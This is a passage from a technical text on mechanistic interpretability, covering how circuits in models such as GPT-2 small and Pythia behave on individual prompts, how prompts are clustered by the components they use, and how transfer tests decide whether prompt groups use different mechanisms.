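
The IOI prompts that the model gets wrong are another subgroup, and estimates of its size differ. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* reports that GPT-2 small fails on about 1% of prompts, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, an audit of the model's internal features, reports about 20%.

| Prompts | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
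| *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, prompts for finding missing heads | 60,000 | 640 | 1.1% |
| *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, test prompts | 100,000 | 884 | 0.9% |
| *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, all prompts | 300 | 61 | 20.3% |
| The same, object is "the keys" | 45 | 42 | 93.3% |
| The same, seven other objects | 255 | 19 | 7.5% |

The two studies score the answers differently. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* compares the logits of the two names and counts an error only if the subject wins. Wang and colleagues' figure of 99.3% uses the same comparison and implies an error rate of 0.7%. The audit lets the model continue the sentence and counts an error if the first word isn't the indirect object. It would therefore count "the" as an error, although "gave the keys to the" can be part of a sensible sentence.

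One object accounts for most of the remaining gap. If the 45 prompts about keys had failed as often as the others, there would have been about 22 errors in 300 prompts, or 7.5%, instead of 61. That is still several times the rate with two candidates. The scoring rule probably explains much of the rest, but the audit also used four different sentence templates and different lists of objects and names, so the comparison doesn't isolate the rule's effect. Scoring the same 300 prompts by the two names alone would do that. It would also help to know which words the model chose instead of the right name, but the audit doesn't report them.

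The model consistently failed on prompts about keys, with failure rates of 75% to 93% across five random samples of prompts. The evidence that the word's second meaning interfered with the task is weaker. In one sample, the feature most strongly associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys", but removing it didn't help, as accuracy on the keys prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%. In the other four samples, a different feature had the strongest association. The keys prompts produced nearly all of the apparent internal signature of failure, since excluding them reduced the number of features that differed significantly between failures and successes from 146 to 5.

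The scoring rule also matters for heatmaps, because researchers often keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly. If they filter prompts with the audit's rule, 3 of the 45 prompts about keys remain, and the average describes a task with seven objects. The two-name rule removes about 1% of prompts and hardly changes the average.

When the failed prompts stay in, a patch can look fully successful even though the model still prefers the wrong name. Suppose that the clean logit difference on a failed prompt is −0.5 and the corrupted one is −3.5. A patch that brings the logit difference back to −0.5 has an effect of 1, because the effect measures how much of the clean behaviour returns, whether or not that behaviour is right. A column in the table for the clean logit difference makes these prompts easy to find.

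### Inputs on which the circuit fails

Averages can hide large disagreements between a circuit and the model on individual inputs, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso showed in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024). In indirect-object identification (IOI), the two disagree systematically on prompts that the model gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* measures how often a circuit picks the same name as GPT-2 small, separately for prompts that the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

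| Circuit | Replacement for everything outside it | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | Averages over prompts with three names | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | Values from one prompt with three names | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | Averages over prompts with three names | 99.1% | 41.7% |
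| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | Values from one prompt with three names | 97.8% | 51.4% |

A rule that always named the indirect object would score 100% in the first column of percentages and 0% in the second. With averages as replacements, the 26 heads come fairly close to this rule. They solve the task better than the model does, which is strange for an explanation of the model. Their faithfulness was 0.956, which researchers would normally take as a sign of success. The model makes so few errors that the circuit still agrees with it on nearly 99% of all prompts.

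The model might have only a weak preference between the two names on the prompts it gets wrong, so that any small difference between circuit and model can change the answer. To check this, the study matched 805 of the 884 errors with correct prompts on which the model's preference was equally strong, to within 0.1 logits. With averages as replacements, the 26 heads agreed with the model on 94.9% of the matched correct prompts and 14.8% of the errors. Weak preferences therefore explain little of this circuit's gap in agreement between correct prompts and errors. They explain more of the gap for the EAP-IG circuit, whose agreement on correct prompts fell from 99.1% to 81.9% after matching.

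Dilution is another possible cause, because errors make up only about 1% of the prompts. The study gave errors half of the total weight in ACDC, an automated method that tests edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, so their rarity is part of the problem, but reweighting also lowered agreement on correct prompts from 98.7% to 91.0%.

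Adding heads worked better. A search over the 3,574 candidates added 63 heads to the original 26. The model made errors on 225 of 26,000 new prompts, and the larger circuit reproduced 75.1% of them, up from 14.2%. Agreement on correct prompts fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. A constant push towards the subject's name, set to do equally well on correct prompts, reproduced 20%. The added heads therefore supply information about which prompts go wrong.

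Much of that information concerns the object. For example, the model wrongly completed "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney". For the 137 errors that the larger circuit gained, the researchers replaced only what the added heads read from the object word, using what they would have read from "snack". The correct name then scored higher than the wrong one on 107 of them.

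Repeating this with the S-inhibition heads held at their original outputs removed 68 of the 107 corrections. So the object word seems to alter the S-inhibition signal, which then turns the name movers towards the subject. A second route starts in the first layer, where five heads change how the model represents the correct name, making it harder for the name movers to retrieve. Patching only this change into the 26-head circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

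The search selected the added heads because they reproduce errors, so the 137 prompts show what these heads do but may not be typical of all the model's failures. The larger circuit still misses 56 of the 225 errors. But the result shows that the object, which most IOI studies treat as interchangeable filler, can determine which of the two names the model favors. The object belongs in the table of per-prompt effects, next to name order and wording.

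## Grouping prompts by the components they use

Splitting prompts into subgroups works only for features that someone thought to record, and most IOI studies would not have recorded the object. Clustering doesn't use labels. The researcher groups prompts on which the same components matter, then looks for what the prompts in each group have in common.

The procedure has six steps:

1. Describe each prompt by a vector with one number per head or edge, either a patching effect or an attribution score.
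2. Scale the numbers, or replace them with ones and zeros that mark which components matter.
3. Choose a measure of distance between two vectors.
4. Run a clustering algorithm.
5. Choose the number of groups.
6. Compare the result with a control that contains no real groups.

The last step matters because most clustering algorithms will divide any data into groups, including pure noise.

### Strength and route

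Step 2 can change the answer completely. In an invented example, a model solves six prompts by two routes. Head Z contributes on every prompt, head X only on prompts 1 to 3, and head Y only on prompts 4 to 6. The table shows how many logits patching each head restores.

| Prompt | X | Y | Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
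| 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

K-means is a common algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups, K, to minimise the sum of squared distances from the points to the centres of their groups. With two groups, the best split of these rows is prompts 1, 2 and 4 against prompts 3, 5 and 6, which separates strong prompts from weak ones. Its sum is 5.5, compared with 16.2 for a split by route. Prompt 1 is closer to prompt 4, which uses a different route (distance 2.8), than to prompt 3, which uses the same heads in the same proportions (distance 3.6).

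Dividing each row by its total turns the rows for prompts 1 to 3 into (0.33, 0, 0.67) and those for prompts 4 to 6 into (0, 0.33, 0.67). Prompts that use the same route now have identical rows, so k-means splits the six prompts by route. In real data, some effects are negative, so the divisor should be the sum of the row's absolute values.

Patching effects are less prone to this problem because their formula already divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Attribution scores are not divided this way. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher) uses a method in which the scores of any set of edges that together carry everything to the output add up to the total effect. Prompts with large total effects therefore tend to have large scores, whichever edges they use.

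Scaling also magnifies noise. If patching had effects of only 0.02, −0.03 and 0.01 on a seventh prompt, scaling would turn them into 0.33, −0.50 and 0.17, which look like a third route. As with small gaps, it is safer to set such prompts aside before scaling.

Marking each component with a one or a zero would also separate the routes here, since X and Z matter on prompts 1 to 3, and Y and Z on prompts 4 to 6. But marking components by the size of their effects discards the sign, so the mixed head from the earlier example would get a one on every prompt. If the researcher suspects effects of opposite sign, signed shares are better.

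### DCD-Cluster step by step

Rai and colleagues add a grouping step to ordinary circuit discovery and call the result Data-driven Circuit Discovery (DCD). The version they tested, DCD-Cluster, works as follows:

1. Score every edge on every prompt with EAP-IG. This gives each prompt a vector with one number per edge.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the total absolute score. Give these edges a one and all the others a zero.
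3. Reduce each vector to 20 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the prompts differ most and keeps each prompt's position along them.
4. Run k-means for every K from 2 to 20.
5. Choose K with the gap statistic.
6. Run the usual circuit discovery separately on the prompts of each group.

Suppose in step 2 a prompt has five edges with absolute scores of 8, 1.5, 0.45, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 10. The top two make up 95% of the total and the top three make up 99.5%, so the method keeps three.

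The gap statistic in step 5 deals with the fact that more groups nearly always fit better. It compares the spread within the groups, W, with the spread that k-means leaves in artificial data without groups. Rai and colleagues generate 20 artificial datasets by scattering points evenly over the range of the real ones. Gap(K) is the average of log W over the artificial datasets minus log W for the real data, so a high value means that the real data form tighter groups than evenly scattered points do. The rule takes the smallest K for which

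Gap(K) ≥ Gap(K + 1) − s

where s allows for random variation between the artificial datasets at K + 1. Suppose the gaps for two, three and four groups are 0.30, 0.52 and 0.53, and s is 0.03. Two groups fail, because 0.30 is below 0.52 − 0.03 = 0.49. Three groups pass, because 0.52 is above 0.53 − 0.03 = 0.50.

DCD-Cluster starts its search at K = 2, so it always divides the prompts into at least two groups. A researcher who wants to know whether the prompts form distinct groups should include K = 1.

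The paper says that all of its clustering uses the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the Jaccard index, but its main results come from k-means on the 20 PCA coordinates, and k-means uses straight-line distance. The two measures differ when prompts keep different numbers of edges. For vectors of ones and zeros, the squared straight-line distance is the number of edges that only one prompt keeps, and the Jaccard distance divides this by the number of edges that at least one prompt keeps.

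The 99% rule may also make the clusters depend on the size of each prompt's total effect again. Wu and colleagues found that prompts with small total effects spread their scores over more edges, so these prompts probably need more edges to reach 99%. Suppose a prompt with a large total effect keeps 1,000 edges, and one with a small total effect keeps the same 1,000 plus 2,000 minor ones. Their Jaccard index is 0.33, even though their main edges are the same. Comparing the average total effect and the average number of kept edges across the clusters would show whether the clusters differ in this way.

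### Trees of circuits and maps of ranks

Franco and colleagues take a traced circuit for each prompt and record which signals it contains on which edges. They compute the Jaccard distance between every pair of circuits and build a tree by average-linkage clustering. The algorithm starts with each prompt in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose members are closest on average, until one group is left. Cutting the tree at a chosen height gives the groups.

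The tree shows groups within groups, which k-means can't do, so the multilingual prompts could divide first by template structure and then by language. Franco and colleagues also ran the procedure on whole components and on edges without their signals, and the templates separated better as the units became finer.

They summarise each group by its most typical circuit, which they call the representative. The model used this circuit on one of the prompts, so the representative can't merge two mechanisms from different prompts the way an averaged circuit can. But it also reflects the peculiarities of that prompt, such as its names and objects.

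Wu and colleagues replace each edge's score with its rank by absolute size, so the strongest edge on a prompt gets 1 and the next gets 2. Ranks remove differences in strength, but they give a lot of weight to edges that hardly matter. In GPT-2 small, an edge that moves from rank 20,000 to rank 25,000 changes the straight-line distance much more than one that moves from rank 1 to rank 100.

Wu and colleagues use UMAP, an algorithm that places points on a plane and tries to keep close neighbours together. The maps are useful for spotting possible groups, but the distances between clumps are unreliable, and the algorithm can break a smooth spread into clumps. The two template groups they found also appear in their matrix of Jaccard indices between circuits, which doesn't depend on the map.

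| Step | Rai and colleagues | Franco and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | Edges holding 99% of the score | Signals on the edges of a traced circuit | Rank of every edge |
| Grouping | k-means after PCA | Average-linkage tree | Inspection of a UMAP map and an overlap matrix |
| Number of groups | Gap statistic, or fixed in advance | Height of the cut | Judged from the plots |
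| Summary of a group | New circuit from its prompts | Most typical prompt's circuit | None |

### Testing the groups against random splits

If a researcher groups prompts by their edge scores and then finds a circuit for each group from the same scores, the circuits will contain different edges even if the groups reflect only noise. Rai and colleagues therefore test the circuits' faithfulness on held-out prompts. As a control, they randomly split the same prompts into groups of the same sizes as the originals, find a circuit for each, and run the same test.

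The first experiment mixed prompts from different tasks, using about 1,000 prompts per model. DCD-Cluster found seven clusters in GPT-2 small, seven in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 11 in Llama, and every cluster contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, four clusters held IOI prompts and three held prompts that continue a repeated sequence of names. The sequence circuits were highly faithful on sequence prompts and scored near zero on almost all IOI prompts, and the IOI circuits showed the reverse pattern. The random groups contained both tasks and their circuits were faithful to both, so their scores did not reveal a division.

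This shows that the method can recover a large, known difference. But the test is easy, because sums and sentences about people share hardly any words, so sorting the prompts by vocabulary would have separated them too.

The harder test used variants of a single task, such as IOI with names and IOI with letters. In seven of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit did clearly worse on the other variant's prompts than the other variant's own circuit did. Four of these pairs came from IOI and three from entity binding, where the variants differed in which of eight boxes the prompt asked about. In all seven pairs, DCD-Cluster put the two variants in different clusters. For two of the 13 variants involved, the third and fourth boxes in Qwen, it spread the prompts over several clusters.

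The faithfulness results were weaker. Four of the seven pairs showed a clear two-block pattern, in which one cluster's circuit worked on one variant and another cluster's circuit worked on the other. A fifth pair showed a weaker, lopsided version. Random splits also showed a boundary between the variants in two of the seven pairs, so clustering had an advantage in two or three. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters did not consistently show more structure than random splits.

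In these tests, Rai and colleagues also gave DCD-Cluster the number of variants as K, because the gap statistic chose a median of 10 groups where there were two or three variants. The algorithm was not given which variant each prompt belonged to, but a researcher with unlabelled prompts wouldn't know the number of variants.

Even clusters that match the prompt variants perfectly are weak evidence of two mechanisms. In Llama, the clusters exactly separated sums in symbols ("10 + 50 =") from sums in words. On the word prompts, the circuit found on symbols scored 1.00 and the circuit found on words scored 0.97. On the symbol prompts, the symbol circuit scored 0.93 and the word circuit scored 0.90. The edge scores did differ between the variants, but the two circuits worked almost equally well on each.

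However, some differences in the text didn't put prompts into different clusters. In both larger models, the same clusters contained entity-binding prompts that separate their clauses with commas and ones that use full stops.

Random splits control for the number and size of the groups but not for wording or strength. To control for wording, the researcher can cluster the prompts by their words alone and test those groups' circuits in the same way. The researcher can also shuffle each scaled column of the table separately across prompts, which preserves each head's histogram but removes any tendency of heads to matter on the same prompts. If the shuffled table produces groups as tight as those from the real table, the clusters are not evidence of separate routes.

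### Errors, rare groups and new prompts

Groups of prompts are only as reliable as the component scores used to form them. When Rai and colleagues tested each circuit on its own kind of prompt, 17 of the 59 plain EAP circuits had a faithfulness below 0.3, including six of the seven for IOI in GPT-2 small. All 69 EAP-IG circuits scored above 0.3, with a median of 0.90. If the scores can't produce a circuit that works on its own prompts, there is little point in clustering them. Even if they can, the groups may still depend on the method, since EAP-IG and RelP rank the components of the same prompt quite differently. A stricter test would be to cluster with both methods and keep only the divisions that appear in both.

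The number of groups depends on the method used to find them. For a mixture of IOI prompts in Qwen, k-means gave five groups after PCA and three after singular value decomposition, a closely related way of reducing the vectors. Two other clustering algorithms gave six and seven. Rai and colleagues chose many of the settings by the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points are to their own group than to the nearest other group. This score favours compact, well-separated groups, which the strong and weak prompts in the six-prompt example also form.

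Clustering is likely to miss rare groups of prompts. GPT-2 small names the wrong person on about 1% of IOI prompts, or about six in a set of 600. PCA keeps the directions that account for the most variation across the whole set, so it may drop the one that distinguishes these six, and giving them their own cluster would reduce the k-means error only slightly. If the researcher already suspects a rare group, it is better to include more of its prompts before clustering.

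Some groups have no obvious description. In Gemma 2 2B, the IOI circuits formed several clusters that did not correspond to name order or wording, and Franco and colleagues suggest that the model responds to finer details of the prompt. A researcher can check each cluster for an unusual share of particular names, objects, prompt lengths or clean logit differences. Checking many features will turn up some chance matches, so any match needs confirming on new prompts.

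How to assign a new prompt to a group is also an open question. The obvious way is to score its edges, apply the same reduction and choose the nearest group centre. This requires a corrupted prompt to pair with the new one, and it assigns every prompt to a group, even one unlike any in the original set. Leaving a prompt unassigned if it is too far from every centre would help with the second problem.

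Choosing whichever group's circuit is most faithful on the new prompt would be worse. Rai and colleagues compute this best score only to check that their circuits together cover the held-out prompts. Computing it requires running the full model first, so it can't be used to predict which mechanism the model will use. Taking the highest score also favours circuits that overshoot, because a faithfulness of 2 ranks above a perfect 1. And adding more circuits raises the best score even when the groups are random.

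## Testing whether two groups of prompts use different mechanisms

Two groups of prompts can yield different circuits even when the model handles both groups the same way. One cause is redundancy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that edges X and Y carry the same signal and that either is enough. ACDC tests edges one at a time and removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold, here 0.0010. On one group of prompts, removing X changes the output by 0.0009, so ACDC drops X and has to keep Y. On the other group, removing X changes the output by 0.0011, so ACDC keeps X and can drop Y. The two circuits then share no edges, although the model uses X and Y the same way on both groups.

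Methods that keep a fixed number of top-ranked edges have a similar problem near the cut-off. Rai and colleagues found circuits on two separate halves of a set of prompts of the same kind, and their Jaccard index was only 0.58. Two random sets of edges of the same size would score about 0.03. So if the circuits for two groups of prompts have a Jaccard index of 0.55, they differ hardly more than circuits found on two halves of the same group.

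### The transfer test

A more direct test is whether the circuit from one group works on the other. It has four steps:

1. Find a circuit on each group, with the same method and the same number of edges.
2. Measure the faithfulness of both circuits on held-out prompts from both groups, which gives four scores.
3. For each group, subtract the score of the other group's circuit from the score of its own circuit. The result is the shortfall.
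4. Compare each shortfall with a noise floor, an estimate of how much the scores vary by chance.

For example, these are the scores for IOI prompts with names and with letters in GPT-2 small:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on names | Faithfulness on letters |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Letters | 0.60 | 0.83 |

The shortfall is 0.73 − 0.60 = 0.13 on names and 0.83 − 0.56 = 0.27 on letters. Both exceed the noise floor of 0.04, so neither circuit transfers.

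To get the noise floor, Rai and colleagues draw two samples of 200 prompts, with replacement, from a group's 200 test prompts and score the group's own circuit on both. They repeat this 2,000 times and take the 95th percentile of the absolute difference between the two scores. A transfer fails only if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two groups' floors. The median floor was 0.056, and floors ranged from 0.013 for a version of addition to 0.219 for a version of entity binding. Another version, in which colours identified the boxes, had a floor of about 1.22 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct because the full model and the corrupted baseline scored almost the same on it, which made the denominator of faithfulness tiny. No shortfall could have exceeded that floor, and Rai and colleagues dropped the pair.

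The shortfall is the difference between two circuits' scores on the same prompts. Comparing one circuit's scores on two groups of prompts would be misleading, because the model's behavior on some prompts is harder for any circuit to reproduce. In GPT-2 small, the BABA circuit scores 0.30 lower on ABBA prompts than on BABA prompts. But the ABBA circuit scores only 0.04 higher than the BABA circuit on ABBA prompts, and this shortfall is within the noise floor.

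### Results for 136 pairs of variants

Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks and compared only pairs that differed in a single respect, such as the number of people, the wording, or the type of label. For the circuits, they used the top 5% of edges under EAP-IG in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen. The table shows how many pairs had circuits that transferred and how many did not.

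| Task | Both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. Many of its pairs come from prompts that list eight objects in eight boxes and differ only in which box the question is about. In Qwen, the circuit found on first-box questions scores 0.27 on eighth-box questions, 0.66 below the eighth-box circuit's 0.93. In their main text, Rai and colleagues describe the 0.93 as the first-box circuit's score on its own prompts, but their full grid of scores gives 0.80 for that. The eighth-box circuit scores 1.22 on first-box questions, so this pair counts as a one-way transfer.

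Edge overlap predicted these outcomes poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for the seven pairs that failed both ways. Rai and colleagues treat these seven as their strongest evidence of different mechanisms. The table gives the shortfalls in percentage points of faithfulness.

| Model | Variants compared | Shortfall on the first variant | Shortfall on the second variant | Noise floor |
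|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Names, letters | 12.7 | 27.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama | Names, letters | 10.1 | 14.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen | Names, letters | 26.9 | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| Llama | Three people, filler sentence | 24.2 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Llama | First box, eighth box | 18.1 | 39.0 | 12.2 |
| Qwen | Third box, eighth box | 12.1 | 53.8 | 5.8 |
| Qwen | Fourth box, eighth box | 5.9 | 30.1 | 5.3 |

Three pairs exceed the floor in one direction by two points or less. In a fourth, the third and eighth boxes in Qwen, the shortfall of 12.1 arises because the third-box circuit overshoots. On third-box prompts, it scores 1.08 and the eighth-box circuit scores 0.96, which is closer to the full model's score. The evidence is therefore clear for three pairs: names and letters in GPT-2 small and in Llama, and the first and eighth boxes in Llama.

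### What a one-way transfer can mean

Rai and colleagues suggest that when transfer is one-way, one mechanism may contain the other, or the two may be distinct but partly overlap. The eighth-box circuit in Qwen is consistent with containment. It scores between 0.86 and 1.22 on all seven other positions, but the circuits for the first six positions score only 0.27 to 0.63 on the eighth.

A one-way result can also come from a poor circuit. On entity-binding prompts with three boxes, the circuit found in Qwen on those same prompts scores 0.41, while the circuits found on prompts with two boxes or four to eight boxes all score at least 0.82. The three-box circuit also falls well short on each of the other six groups' prompts. All six pairs therefore count as one-way transfers, although the most likely explanation is that the search for the three-box circuit went badly. The noise floor doesn't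 account for this, because it resamples the test prompts and keeps the circuit fixed. To get a better floor, one could find several circuits on fresh prompts from the same group and measure the shortfalls between them.

The test also ignores overshooting, since a circuit fails only when its score is too low. On two-box prompts, Qwen's eight-box circuit scores 1.98 and its two-box circuit scores 1.11. The test counts this transfer as a success, although the eight-box circuit produces nearly twice the effect of the full model. Measuring each score's distance from 1 would also treat overshooting as an error.

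Finally, transfer in both directions doesn't guarantee a single mechanism. A circuit that includes 5% of a large model's edges may contain two mechanisms, as the circuits found on mixed tasks did. Repeating the test with several smaller circuits helps to rule this out.

### A circuit that favours the wrong verb

A circuit transferred to another prompt can also favor the wrong answer. In an appendix example from *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu and colleagues' circuit from the senators prompt gave the intended verb form a margin of −0.22 on "The teachers the parent". The caption describes the prompts as IOI, but the text and prompts are about subject–verb agreement, and the margin is a difference in probabilities, whereas the researchers used logits for IOI.

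Wu and colleagues also describe the case as an attempt to encourage plural verbs, but "The teachers the parent", paired with the corrupted prompt "The teachers the parents", matches one of their templates for singular verbs. If the prompt is printed correctly and they scored it by that template, the senators circuit made the model favour plural verbs where a singular one was right.

They conclude that the circuit pushed the model in the opposite direction from the one intended. The margin alone doesn't establish this. Everything outside the circuit carries activations from the corrupted prompt, which calls for the other verb form. A circuit with no relevant edges would therefore give the corrupted prompt's own margin, which is normally negative. If that margin was about −0.22 here, the senators circuit did nothing on the teachers prompt, and if it was −0.10, the circuit lowered the margin.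 The appendix doesn't give this value. Reporting faithfulness would distinguish these cases, because it sets the corrupted score to 0. A circuit with no effect then scores about 0, and a harmful one scores below 0.

The senators circuit doesn't work on the teachers prompt, but each circuit came from a single prompt and may reflect details of that prompt.

### Circuits that differ in structure but not in function

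*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) reports a case in which circuits differ systematically between groups of prompts but do the same job. The paper studies a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated words with random ones.

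Makou and colleagues compared groups of prompts that differ only in how common their words are. They sorted words by their frequency in The Pile, the text that the Pythia models trained on, into four bands matched for word length. A control group drew on all four bands in proportion to how often the words occur. For each of the five groups, they generated three new sets of prompts and ran ACDC on each set in each of the five models, which gave 75 circuits. Replacing the edges of any one circuit with corrupted values cut accuracy to below 0.5%.

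Each band has three circuits, so the researchers could compare overlap between bands with overlap within a band. The table also shows how accurate circuits from the two rarer bands are on prompts from the two more common bands, and vice versa.

| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Rare-word circuit on common words | Common-word circuit on rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
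| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 43.1% | 29.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 92.5% | 83.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 92.1% | 71.7% |

Circuits from the same word-frequency band overlap slightly more than circuits from different bands. The confidence interval for the gap excludes zero in every model, so word frequency affects which edges ACDC selects. Circuits also transfer better in one direction between bands than in the other, by up to 20 percentage points. From these results alone, a researcher could reasonably conclude that the models have extra mechanisms for rare words.

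To test that idea, Makou and colleagues took the edges that appeared in all five groups, which they call the universal core, and added the edges that appeared in only one group. If those extra edges served only that group, they should help it much more than the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding the edges specific to the rarest words raises accuracy by 30 points on those words and by an average of 27 points on the other groups. Makou and colleagues call the ratio, 27 / 30 = 90%, transfer efficiency. A value near 100% means that the edges help the other groups, on average, about as much as their own.

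The measured values ranged from 81% in Pythia-70M to 97% in Pythia-1.4B. Only 1–2% of the band-specific edges were stable across the three draws, compared with 57–82% of the universal core. The band-specific edges seem to be interchangeable, with ACDC finding them on some runs and not on others.

A small advantage for the edges' own band remained, between 1.6 and 2.9 percentage points of accuracy. It was statistically significant when everything outside the circuit was replaced with values from corrupted prompts, but not in any model when averages were used. Replacing the outside edges with zeros also shrank the advantage to at most 1.2 points, but that method left the larger models near chance, so there was little room for a difference to appear. This suggests that the advantage comes at least partly from the choice of replacement.

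The universal core, meaning the edges that appeared in every circuit, recovered only 14–71% of the full circuit's accuracy, and the share was lower in larger models. But the edges that appeared in most groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring an edge to appear in every circuit is too strict when a model has redundant connections, because any one run may leave out an edge that the others include.

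Makou and colleagues also ran interchange interventions between the frequency bands and found that the internal representations were interchangeable. This complements the transfer test, which compares sets of edges but doesn't directly show whether they carry the same information.

Circuit size explains the lopsided transfer more simply than a special mechanism does. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were bigger, so they included more of the edges that the other groups needed. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, circuits contained 3.2% of all edges for the rarest band and 2.5% for the most common one. When the researchers repeated the study on subject–verb agreement, the circuits for rare words weren't consistently larger, and the direction of the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. The agreement circuits again differed between bands, transferred broadly, and shared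 a core that recovered nearly all of their accuracy.

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it would have detected a difference had one existed. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow two rules, with a cue in the prompt to select between them. One rule was to copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the query, and the other was to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised list of word pairs. Removing components showed that the two rules relied on different parts of the model in six of the trained models. In these six, the procedure that had found no specialisation by word frequency detected differences in both structure and function.

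This control involves two very different rules, so it doesn't show that the tests would detect subtle differences. The researchers estimate that an own-band advantage had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Their circuits also combine all token positions and treat each component as a unit, so the tests could miss a difference between positions or between features inside one head.

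They also warn that many studies, when running a circuit, let every component in it send its clean output to all later components, even along edges that the circuit leaves out. In their experiments, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A circuit could pass a transfer test run this way because of edges it doesn't contain.

These results don't contradict the failures Rai and colleagues found. Changing how common the words are leaves the structure of a copying prompt intact, and there is little reason for a model to copy rare words by a different method. Replacing names with letters or asking about a different box changes more of what the model has to do. But the copying result shows that low overlap is weak evidence of different mechanisms by itself. Circuits from the same band in Pythia-1.4B have an average Jaccard index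 of 0.385, lower than the overlap for five of the seven pairs that failed both ways.

### The same test for a single head

The transfer test also works for a single attention head, with patching effects instead of faithfulness scores. If a head has a large effect on two groups of prompts, A and B, the researcher can patch its output from a clean group B prompt into a corrupted run from group B, then repeat the patch with an output from group A. The two donor prompts should have the same names and correct answer, so that they differ mainly in their group. The donor from group B should also be a different prompt from the one being patched. Otherwise the patch within the group would have an unfair advantage, because its donor would match the receiving prompt in every detail.

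The table gives invented effects for three heads. "A into B" means patching a head's output from a group A prompt into a run on a group B prompt.

| Patch | Same role in both groups | Different role in each group | Matters only in group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A into A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B into B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| A into B | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.40 |
| B into A | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

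The first two rows are the usual effects averaged within each subgroup. They are identical for a head with one role and a head with two, and only the patches across groups distinguish these heads. For the head that matters only in group A, the effect of A into B shows whether later components could use its output on group B prompts. If the effect is high, they could, but the head doesn't produce a useful output there.

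The shortfall on group B is the effect of patching from B into B minus the effect of patching from A into B. To estimate its noise floor, the researcher can randomly split the donor prompts within group B and compare the effects of the two halves. If the groups differ in wording, the researcher should also patch between group B prompts that are worded differently. If that lowers the effect as much as patching from group A does, the difference in wording explains the shortfall.

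Patching a head's output from one group into the other can fail even when the head does the same job in both, because its signal can take a different value in each group. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, for example, carry the position of the subject's first mention, which is second in ABBA prompts and first in BABA prompts. Their output from an ABBA prompt makes the name movers attend less to the second name. In a BABA prompt the second name is the right answer, so the patch would favour the wrong name and have a negative effect.

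To separate these cases, the researcher can write down what each hypothesis predicts before patching. If the head uses one code with two values, the patch should consistently move the model towards the other name. If the groups use different codes, the patch should have little systematic effect on which name the model chooses. An effect of −0.40 is therefore better evidence of a shared role than an effect near zero.

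Patching a head's output doesn't show how the head gets its information, so the researcher also has to patch the incoming connections across groups, as in the experiment proposed earlier for head 9.9. The main difficulty in deciding whether a head has a consistent role is that its output can transfer even when its inputs don't. Makou and colleagues interpret the finding that name movers receive different signals under different templates as different internals serving the same function. Someone who wants to predict how changing an earlier head will affect ABBA and BABA prompts would have good reason to count these internals as two mechanisms.

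Head X may be part of the mechanism for group B even if patching it there has no effect. Another head may compensate when X changes, or X may have no effect in denoising because it needs an input that is missing from the corrupted run. The evidence that two groups use different heads is stronger if X matters only for group A and Y matters only for group B, in both noising and denoising. The researcher should then corrupt X and Y together on group B. If this does no more damage than corrupting Y alone, X probably plays no part there. If it does much more, X does contribute, and Y was compensating when only X was corrupted.

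## Attribution graphs for single prompts

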